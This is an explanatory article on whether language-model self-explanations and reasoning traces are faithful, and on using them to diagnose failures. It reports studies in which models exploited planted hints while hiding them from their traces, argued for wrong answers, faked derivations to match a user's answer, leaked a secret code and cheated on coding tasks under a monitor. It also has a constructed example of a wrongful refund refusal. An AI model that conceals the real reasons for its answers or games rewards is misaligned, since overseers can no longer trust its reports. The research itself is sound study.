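# Using a language model's own explanations to diagnose its failures

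## What a model's explanation is and what it could be evidence for

An explanation here means any text in which a language model gives reasons for its own output, such as why it rejected a claim or suggested a diagnosis. Engineers read explanations when an answer turns out badly because the reasons sometimes identify the fault, such as a rule that the model applied against clear evidence. But the model generates these reasons as output too, so they may not be why it gave the answer. How much more evidence someone needs depends on what they want to claim.

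### How a model writes an answer and a reason

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop stops at a special end token or at a length limit. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loop in detail.

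The pick is usually a random draw. In the formula that *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives, the model assigns each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the chance of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, so a single output is weak evidence about a model. Testers instead measure the behaviour rate, which is the share of repeated samples on one input that show the behaviour under study.

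Explanations come in two kinds, which differ in when the model writes them. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on the task, before it answers. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 from Pythagoras' theorem, adds the three lengths and answers 30. The "13" is already in the text when the model writes "30", so it can affect what follows. A post-hoc explanation is one the model gives after its answer, usually because someone asked. The model generates it the same way, but the answer is already fixed.

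The difference is easy to state in symbols, as *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable control of mobile networks, does for the trace. Write x for the input, t for the trace and y for the answer:

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t).

The model samples the trace first and then samples the answer given the trace, so the trace can be a cause of the answer. A post-hoc explanation e is sampled after the answer y, in the order p(y | x) · p(e | x, y), so e cannot have caused y. Even when a trace comes first, it may not have influenced the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that models often settle on an answer internally before the trace arrives at it.

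### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly states what determined the model's output.

A sum shows how the two come apart. In the work behind Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method, in which one carries the 1. Inside the network the researchers found something else: one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and a parallel path that worked out the last digit. Claude's explanation was plausible and not faithful. Now suppose that it had written "I guessed somewhere in the nineties, worked out separately that the number ends in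 5, and put the two together." Many readers would find that an odd way to add, yet it would be much closer to what the researchers found. (Only closer, because by Anthropic's own account the method captures a fraction of the total computation.)

Reading an explanation and finding it sensible therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this kind of judgement measures plausibility. A person who could see directly that the explanation was right would already understand the model and not need the explanation. There is also no known correct explanation to compare it with, a difficulty that *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) stresses for language models in particular. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined search will always find some input on which it fails. The practical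 question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The stated steps must matter to the conclusion (if negating a step leaves the answer unchanged, that step did not matter). The conclusion must depend on the steps. The explanation must not leave out a critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound. To illustrate the second condition, they imagine adding a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", to the triangle problem. If a model copies the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, its stated steps are not the real reason for its answer.

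Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they still call all four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness must be dropped as a condition when explanations are used for diagnosis, because someone looking for a fault needs an accurate account of the bad reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows that a wrong answer can come with a faithful account of how the model reached it.

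### A refused refund

In this constructed example, a shop uses an assistant built on a language model to decide refund requests. A customer reports that the hinge on a lamp has snapped and attaches a photograph that clearly shows the break. The shop's policy document contains the sentence "The hinge cannot fail." The assistant refuses the refund. In its reasoning trace, it writes that the photograph shows a broken hinge, that under the policy this part cannot fail, and that the request therefore does not qualify.

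If the trace is faithful, this is a priority override, meaning that the model has the relevant evidence but a rule, goal, prior belief or authority outweighs it. A failure mode is a way of going wrong that recurs across many inputs, so this refused refund is part of one only if the same thing happens with other parts, customers and rules.

The words "has the relevant evidence" matter as well. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, put it well: an image that a model can barely see should lose to a clear document, but a clear image should not lose to a document that merely asserts the opposite. They tested four small open models on 2,000 questions about photographs, in some conditions attaching a document with a false answer. For each item they measured how strongly the model leaned towards one answer (in log-odds) given the image alone, given the document alone, and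 given both, and then fitted

lean with both = a × lean from image + b × lean from document.

A reasoner who combined independent evidence correctly would have a = b = 1. The ratio b/a was 1.23 and 1.32 for two of the models, which means they gave the document too much weight relative to their own reading of the image. A third model was nearly balanced at 0.94, and the fourth, at 0.68, gave the document too little relative weight. So some models tend to let text override their reading of the image, but we can't assume that every model does.

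The same experiment shows how easy it is to mistake other behaviour for an override. Basavaraj and Chandel paired their items so that the image showed A and the document claimed B in one, and the reverse in the other. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model, the model gave the same answer both times, so it favoured that answer whichever source supported it. The refund assistant might favour "refuse" in the same way. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) adds that a model can side with the text even when it gives more weight to visual evidence, because the text may be the stronger evidence in that case. The refusal alone does not show which of these happened.

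### Four claims about one explanation

The assistant's trace could support at least four different claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Claim | In the refund case | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The assistant wrote this trace | A complete log of input, output, model version and settings | Whether any of it is true |
| Visible fault | The trace accepts that the hinge broke, then treats it as unbreakable | The trace, read beside the photograph and the policy | Whether the fault affected the decision |
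| Behavioural | Without the policy sentence, the assistant would grant the refund | Repeated runs on edited inputs | How the network gets from the sentence to the refusal |
| Internal causal | A particular state inside the network produced the refusal | Measurements and interventions inside the network | Other routes to the same refusal, and untested inputs |

We can check records to see whether the model wrote an explanation. It may not have, for example if the text on the screen is a summary that another program wrote.

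To see a fault in a trace, a reader needs something to compare it with. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied models that received conflicting instructions from sources of different authority. They could sort the failures by reading traces because they already knew which instructions conflicted and which should win. Some traces omitted or misstated an instruction. Others stated the instructions correctly but ranked them wrongly, which is similar to priority override. In a third group, the trace reached the right decision but the response violated it. For example, one model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed it while describing its instructions in pseudocode. Because a correct trace does not guarantee a correct response, Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as diagnostic evidence, not an infallible record.

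Testing the behavioural claim requires changing the input. A counterfactual edit alters the factor that the explanation names, while a control edit makes a change of similar size that should not affect the behaviour if the explanation is right. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues state explicitly that this is a claim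 about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

A claim about what inside a model caused its answer requires experiments on the network itself. Anthropic's researchers found that a representation of Texas was active while Claude answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they swapped it for the representation of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Without the swap, they would have shown only a correlation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*: if an internal state predicts that a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that the refusal is readable from that state. If altering the state changes the refusal, they can say that the alteration has this effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that they have found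 *the* mechanism of refusal.

### Why evidence for a weaker claim does not carry over

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, explains why these steps need separate evidence. The paper is about what language models write about human decisions, but its argument applies equally to what they write about their own. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a rationale for it, and explaining it. Accurate forecasts are evidence that a model can predict decisions, and readers' approval is evidence that it can give good rationales. Neither shows that it can explain a decision, because an explanation has to track what actually produced the decision, and a model can do the other two things well without that.

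If the refund assistant happens to refuse most requests for expensive items, a simple program that uses only prices could predict its refusals. A second language model, given the photograph, the policy and the outcome, could write a rationale as convincing as the assistant's own. Together, they would predict the decisions and give reasons for them, but the reasons would have nothing to do with the predictions. A test that this pair would pass therefore cannot show that the assistant's explanation is true. Wang proposes naming such alternatives in advance and looking for evidence on which they would fail.

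Evidence for one claim in the table does not establish the next claim up, because the evidence could be the same whether or not that next claim is true. The log would look the same whether or not the stated reasons were real. A mistake in the written reasoning may have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 and then continues with the correct value, 13. And if deleting the policy sentence turns refusals into refunds, that result would not show whether the sentence had outweighed the photograph or distorted how the model read it.

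Researchers often skip these steps. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and classified 21.7% of them as making central claims that depend on the trace describing the model's internal computation. One of their examples is diagnosing a model's errors by reading its trace. The classifier was itself a language model working from excerpts, so the figure is an estimate.

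A team does not always need the strongest kind of evidence. If deleting one sentence from the prompt reliably stops the wrongful refusals, and a control edit does not, the team knows enough to try rewriting that sentence, even without knowing what happens inside the network. Access to the model's internals matters more when edits cannot rule out competing explanations and the choice of repair depends on which one is right.

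In practice, the team works through the claims in order. It collects explanations together with the exact inputs and settings that produced them, and reads them for recurring faults, such as a rule that repeatedly overrides the evidence. It tests each suspected fault by editing the input and counting how often the behaviour changes. It then measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The team decides only after these tests how strong a claim it can make, and whether a claim about internal causes is worth the extra work. Finally, it makes the repair and runs the same tests on fresh cases, including requests where the policy is right and the customer is wrong.

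## Why an explanation is not a record of the computation

An ordinary program can log each step as it takes it, so a line in the log is evidence that the step happened. But when a customer asks the refund assistant why it refused, the language model generates an explanation token by token, just as it generated the refusal, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match what happened inside the network when it refused.

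Training does not force a model's explanations to match its computation either. A model first learns to predict human writing, which includes many people giving reasons, so it learns what reasons usually sound like. Developers then train it to produce responses that human raters or automatic graders score highly. A rater normally sees only the text, not the network's internal states, so a convincing explanation can earn the same score whether or not it is faithful. Even if training did favour faithful explanations, the model might be unable to put into words the states that decided its answer.

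### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 included carrying the 1, but this did not match the two paths that Anthropic's researchers found inside the network. They found these paths by tracing which features led to the answer. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.

In the path that estimated the sum, features for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. In the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number between 87 and 97 ends in 5, so the rough sum and the last digit are enough to give 95.

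The researchers also checked whether Claude had carried the 1 in the conversation where they asked for its method. They traced the 95 in that longer exchange and found the same features as before, so Claude had not carried the 1.

An experiment on a different text gives some evidence that the last-digit feature does arithmetic. The feature was also active when the model was predicting the year of publication in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is the sum of the volume number, which ends in 6, and the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, so it ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

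Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which mention carrying, while it learned to add through whatever adjustments to the network made its predictions more accurate. No step in training compared the explanation it learned with the method it learned.

### Sarkar's argument and its limits

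Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the stronger claim that such explanations cannot reflect the mechanism at all. Suppose a model has produced an output and a user asks it to explain that output. The model writes the explanation in another run. An explanation grounded in the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the parameters or the activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text) that produced the output. If the model cannot draw on these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain.

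He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases.

The argument depends on a condition that Sarkar does not test. Almost all current language models are transformers, which at each new token can draw on activations they computed at earlier tokens. The software usually keeps these activations in memory. Much of the internal activity behind a refusal is therefore still available when the model explains the refusal. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses any of this activity.

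An explanation can also be right without such access. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because it learned to do so in training. The refund assistant could reread the policy and its own refusal and correctly infer, as an outside observer might, that the sentence about hinges led to the refusal. Sarkar allows that an exoplanation may happen to be correct. A good guess is useful to a team looking for a fault, as long as the team tests it.

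The team also doesn't always need a description of the mechanism. Sarkar points out that people explain their behaviour to one another without mentioning neurons, and that this is enough for most everyday purposes. His argument is a good reason not to trust a model's claims about the internal causes of its behaviour, but it is a much weaker objection to using an explanation to decide which sentence of the policy to delete first.

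### Putting a concept into the network and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can report on its internal states by creating a state himself and then asking about it. To obtain an activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it responded, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern v to the activations h at one layer of the network while the model was answering a different question:

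h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before it named the concept. Otherwise it could have noticed that it was writing about bread and worked out the rest from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials with no injection, the production models never reported one. Lindsey also injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the normal answer is no. The models did not say yes more often, so the injection was not simply making them agreeable.

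Some of a model's statements about itself therefore depend on its internal states, contrary to Sarkar's argument. But the best model failed in four out of five trials, even under the most favourable settings. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the rest of a successful response. For example, the experiment could not confirm Claude's description of an injected pattern as "overly intense".

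In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the response himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activations before the forced response, the model was more likely to claim the word as its own, and it made up a story about why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the forced response had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared, but its stated reason was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

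In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The results varied greatly depending on which layer received the injection.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False reports in control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
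| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. That rate was lower than its rate of reporting injections, but still worryingly high.

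Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model could correctly report an alteration by detecting only that its state is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone altering its activations. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models were responding to anything unusual, not specifically to injections. The question remains open for Claude Opus 4.1, which Singh and colleagues could not test this way because outsiders have no access to its activations.

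Relevant information can also be present in the network and never reach the text. In trials where the models denied any injection, Lederman and Mahowald measured the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers. It was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control runs, but the later layers then suppressed it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar signal in a smaller Qwen model, even when the injection had altered only the stored activations from an earlier turn of the conversation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces introspective reports in three families of models to particular attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

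These results don't measure how often everyday explanations are faithful. An injected pattern is unlike anything a model meets in ordinary use, so noticing one is weak evidence that the model can report, for example, why it refused a refund. The open models went wrong most often in naming the pattern's content. That should worry anyone who uses explanations to find faults, because an explanation that exposes a priority override has to name the rule that took priority.

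People's explanations of their own behaviour are not much more reliable. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often confabulate these explanations, meaning that they make up a reason and sincerely believe it. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to their models, which detect that something has happened and then produce an invented account of what it was. The causes may differ, but the resemblance makes fluent self-explanation look like weak evidence of self-knowledge in both people and models. A model is at least easier to check, because a team can give it the same request a hundred times with one sentence changed, whereas a person would remember being asked before.

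### Planted hints

A reasoning trace escapes part of Sarkar's argument, because it can influence the answer. It may still leave out something that mattered. The difficulty is to know what mattered, and the planted-hint experiment gets round this by having the experimenter supply the influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, say C.
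3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer to C.
4. Read the traces in those cases and count how many mention the hint.

In April 2025 Anthropic published a study of this kind, crediting the design to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises that earlier work as finding that models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their chains of thought. Anthropic tested whether the same was true of two reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer: its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or made-up metadata that contained an answer. Other hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer.

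| Type of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it | DeepSeek R1 mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| All types, on average | 25% | 39% |
| The group that included unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Traces that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Omissions also seemed more common on harder questions.

These figures measure how often the trace left out one cause that the experimenter knew about. They do not mean that 75% of what Claude wrote was false, because a trace might omit the professor and still contain true statements about the question.

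The figures do show how little a reader can conclude from silence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a hint decided an answer, and suppose the model never mentions a hint it did not use. If it mentions the hints it does use 25% of the time, then a trace with no mention of the hint lowers the reader's estimate only from 50% to about 43%:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

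Training can make it even less informative that a trace doesn't mention a hint. In a further experiment, Anthropic planted hints to wrong answers and rewarded the models for choosing them. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. At a 2% mention rate, a reader who thought it 50% likely that the model had used the hint should lower that estimate only to 49.5% after seeing no mention of it. Instead of mentioning the hint, the models often argued for the wrong option. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint wrongly gives fish as the answer to a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, and the model writes at length about why fish is correct. The reward depended only on the answer, so it didn't encourage the models to mention the hint.

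Something similar happens outside quizzes. Tapwal and colleagues asked language models to judge pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extractive system, which copies sentences out of the document. They changed only the labels on the summaries. In some trials the labels were correct, in some they were swapped, and in some the summaries carried an impressive but meaningless badge. The swapped labels and the badges changed both the verdicts and the reasons the models gave for them. The researchers also compared explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same, because a change of verdict could not account for any change in the reasons there.

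### Why the hint test loses its signal

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 both date from early 2025, so their rates should not be carried over to current models. Rerunning the test may not help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "vanishing signal", in which tests that depend on tricking a model or catching it in an error stop working as models become harder to trick and make fewer errors.

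If a weak model answers 1,000 quiz questions with misleading hints, follows the hint on 300 and mentions it in 75 of those explanations, it mentions the hint 25% of the time, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. A stronger model might follow the hint on only five questions and mention it once. That is a rate of 20%, but with five cases the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 70%. Those five questions are also likely to be unusual, and so a poor guide to the rest. Using hints to the right answer doesn't solve the problem, because a model that already knows the answer gives the same response with or without the hint, so the experimenter cannot tell whether it used the hint.

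In the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

A model that resists planted hints may still answer for reasons it does not state. Changing a detail of the question can show this without a hint. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The study took only one output for each input, so any single reversal might be due to chance. If the reversal held up over repeated runs, the stated principle could not be the whole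 reason for the choice.

### When the trace does part of the work

Anthropic mentions as a limitation of its hint study that the questions were not difficult enough to require a reasoning trace. A model that could choose its answer without writing anything did not need to include its real reasons in the trace.

Other tasks do require writing. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token. For a longer calculation, it has to write out intermediate results, like the 13 in the triangle problem. If a model gets a long calculation right only when it writes out the steps, those steps are part of the computation, and a mistake in one of them may have caused a wrong answer.

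Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its trace would also mention hints more often. The rate of mentioning them initially rose by 63% of its starting value on one evaluation and by 41% on another. It then levelled off, and even with much more training it did not exceed 28% on the first and 20% on the second. So, at least on these tests, relying more on the trace did not make it close to complete.

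Difficulty can also have the opposite effect when a task is beyond the model even with written steps. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out, by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The trace gave the cosine as 0.8. The researchers could see inside the network that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the trace changed to arrive at the new one. The trace looked equally like working on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can do. There, the model did compute the root of 64, and it reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

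Barez and colleagues require an explanation to meet all four of their conditions, so they would reject even a useful trace that left out a critical cause. That standard is right for someone who wants to say why a model gave its answer, but it is stricter than a team needs when it is only looking for places where something may have gone wrong. A trace can omit a hint and still contain the arithmetic slip that produced a wrong total. Mayne and colleagues also find that explanations help other models predict what a model will do.

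A trace is therefore likely to be better evidence of the computation when the task required the model to write out intermediate steps. The refund assistant could have used the photograph and the policy to reach a refusal without writing anything down. Its remark that the hinge cannot fail may be the reason for the refusal, or it may just be a sentence that fits well between the evidence and the verdict. If the assistant had needed to add up the customer's eleven instalments and deduct a fee, there would be more reason to think it used the sums in its trace.

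## Asking for explanations and recording them

A team collecting explanations has to decide whether to read the trace or ask a question afterwards, whether to ask it in the same conversation, how to word it and how many samples to take. These choices can change the explanation, and sometimes the answer, so explanations are comparable only if the team obtained them in the same way.

### The trace or a later question

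If the model writes a reasoning trace without being asked to explain itself, the team should save that trace first. The trace may have influenced the answer, which a later reply could not have done, and collecting it doesn't require changing the prompt. It also gives an observer more evidence than the model's actions alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues used one language model to judge the behavior of others, such as whether they had cheated on an impossible coding task. The monitor did significantly better when given only the trace than when given only the actions and final answers.

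A later question can cover things that the trace leaves out, but models often leave them out of their replies too. In an experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), multiple-choice questions came with a sentence endorsing a wrong option, for instance as a domain expert's conclusion. The sentence raised the rate at which four models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked in a separate turn to explain their answers, three of the models attributed the answer to the sentence in at most 1.8% of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Even if all those mentions came from items where the sentence had changed the answer, they would account for only about 3% of such items for the three models and 10% for the fourth. These rates are lower than the 25% and 39% that Anthropic found in traces, but the models and hints were different, so the comparison is loose.

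Asking a model for its reason after the fact works better when the reason is already written in the conversation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model is supposed to have secretly chosen one of ten options. When the earlier text stated the choice, the models could report it reliably, and when it also stated a reason, they repeated that reason. When the model had picked an option at random, its later explanation fitted the pick, but that doesn't show that the reason it gave had caused the pick.

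A team can use both kinds of explanation. In a preliminary test, Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the traces the models wrote while answering. This substantially improved the monitor's judgements in many settings.

It is safer to leave the original prompt unchanged, save the answer and ask for reasons afterwards than to ask for both at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for an explanation made the answers less accurate, as did adding "Please answer this question". If the refund assistant normally replies without giving reasons, a version that must give reasons first may refuse different requests, and the team would then be diagnosing a system that no customer uses. A team that does add a request for reasons should run the same inputs with and without it and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

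### When the provider shows only a summary

Some providers do not release the trace. Anthropic's interface never returns the raw text, according to *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation. Customers can request a summary written by a different model. On many recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, they get an empty field unless they request the summary.

A summary can still suggest what to test. But an odd phrase may come from the summariser, and a reason missing from the summary may have been in the trace. Suppose that when a hint decides the model's answer, the trace mentions it 25% of the time, and the summariser keeps 80% of those mentions. A reader would then see the hint in only 20% of those cases, so its absence from the summary would be even weaker evidence that the hint didn't matter than its absence from the full trace.

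If the provider withholds the model's reasoning trace, asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply may not help. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning. The team can instead ask which facts and rules the decision was based on, and should log any refusals, because leaving them out could bias the sample. It should also record whether the trace field is empty or missing. On Anthropic's interface, an empty field means the provider withheld the text, while a missing field can mean the model skipped the reasoning because the request was simple.

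A team that runs an open model on its own hardware can save the whole trace. But if customers use a different model, the trace is evidence about the open model rather than the one customers use.

### The same conversation or a new one

If the team asks for an explanation in the same conversation, the model still has access to the original input and its own answer, but it may not have access to its trace. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* stated that Claude could see only the traces from the latest turn or tool session. The company's current interface supplies an encrypted copy of the trace, and the server can reconstruct the trace only if the customer's software sends that copy back unchanged. The team therefore needs to know what its software sent back to determine what the model could consult.

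*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for staying in the same conversation. The researchers had ten open models do two tasks: judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and judge whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to make a minimal edit to the text that would change its own answer. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model and counted the edit as faithful if the answer did change. Editing in the same conversation had a higher success rate than editing in a separate one in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but the average gain was small, from about 62% to 65%.

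The drawback is that a model may defend an answer because it is its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when that answer was visible. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference, and the model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. The experiment measured changes of mind, not explanations, but a model that sticks with its own answer may also look for reasons to support it.

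For comparison, the team can start a new conversation, paste in the request, the policy and the refusal, say that another system made the decision, and ask why it refused. If the explanation matches the one from the original conversation, the model may have inferred both from the text. If they differ, the team should test both, since either could be right.

When the team has several questions, it should ask each one in a separate copy of the conversation. Otherwise the model's answer to the first question becomes part of the input to the second.

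### Wording the question

Here are two ways to ask about the refused refund:

- **Leading:** "Why did you let the policy override the photograph?"
- **Good:** "Which details of the request, the photograph or the policy affected your decision, and how?"

The leading question assumes a priority override, so the model can answer it fluently even if no override took place. The good question lets the model name other causes, such as a misread photograph.

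After asking the open question, the team can ask about a suspected cause without assuming that it mattered. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) uses questions of the form "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?" In the refund case, the cue would be the sentence about hinges. The model's reply is a prediction that the team can check by deleting the sentence. It helps to ask the same question about a sentence that should be irrelevant, such as the shop's opening hours. If the model answers that deleting either sentence would change the decision, it may be agreeing with whatever the question suggests. The open question has to come first because the team's suspicion could influence the model's answer once the model has read it.

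Different kinds of question can also produce conflicting explanations. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) looks at models deciding whether two records describe the same thing. When the models rated which parts of the input mattered, their ratings agreed only to a limited extent with the changes they said would reverse their decision. Other prompting strategies did not fully fix this. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models asked for an edit that would change their answer tend to make one so large that it reveals little. When asked for a minimal edit, they often make one that fails to change the answer.

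Suggestive wording can also come from elsewhere in the prompt. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In one condition, the model also had a tool that was described as resetting its "processing state" and recommended for "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, a neutral tool reported that all services were running normally. None of the 200 runs succeeded.

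| Model | Change in rating after the reset tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the reset tool. Szeider then varied the wording of the tool's description and return message separately. The soothing description with a plainer message still lowered ratings by an average of 1.29 points, so the description was enough to produce the effect. The models' verbal descriptions of their state didn't change significantly.

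The comparison with the neutral tool has some weaknesses. The models chose when to use the tools, and Opus used the neutral one only 10 times and Gemini only 11. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant.

Telling the models to ignore the soothing language did not reliably fix the problem. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after using the reset tool, Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to draw a conclusion. Szeider suggests that the models may have written what fitted the story of a reset, or that the description may have changed their internal state, which they then reported correctly, as a patient may really feel less pain after a placebo. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going.

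Szeider measured ratings of a state, not reasons for a decision, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to the refund assistant. His results are still a good reason to check everything the model reads for suggestive language, including tool descriptions and the names of fields it must fill in. They also suggest that a team should rewrite a leading question instead of adding an instruction to ignore its slant. As a check adapted from Szeider's method, the team can ask "Was the policy the main reason?" in one copy of the conversation and "Was the photograph the main reason?" in another. If the model says yes to both, neither reply is much evidence of why it made the decision.

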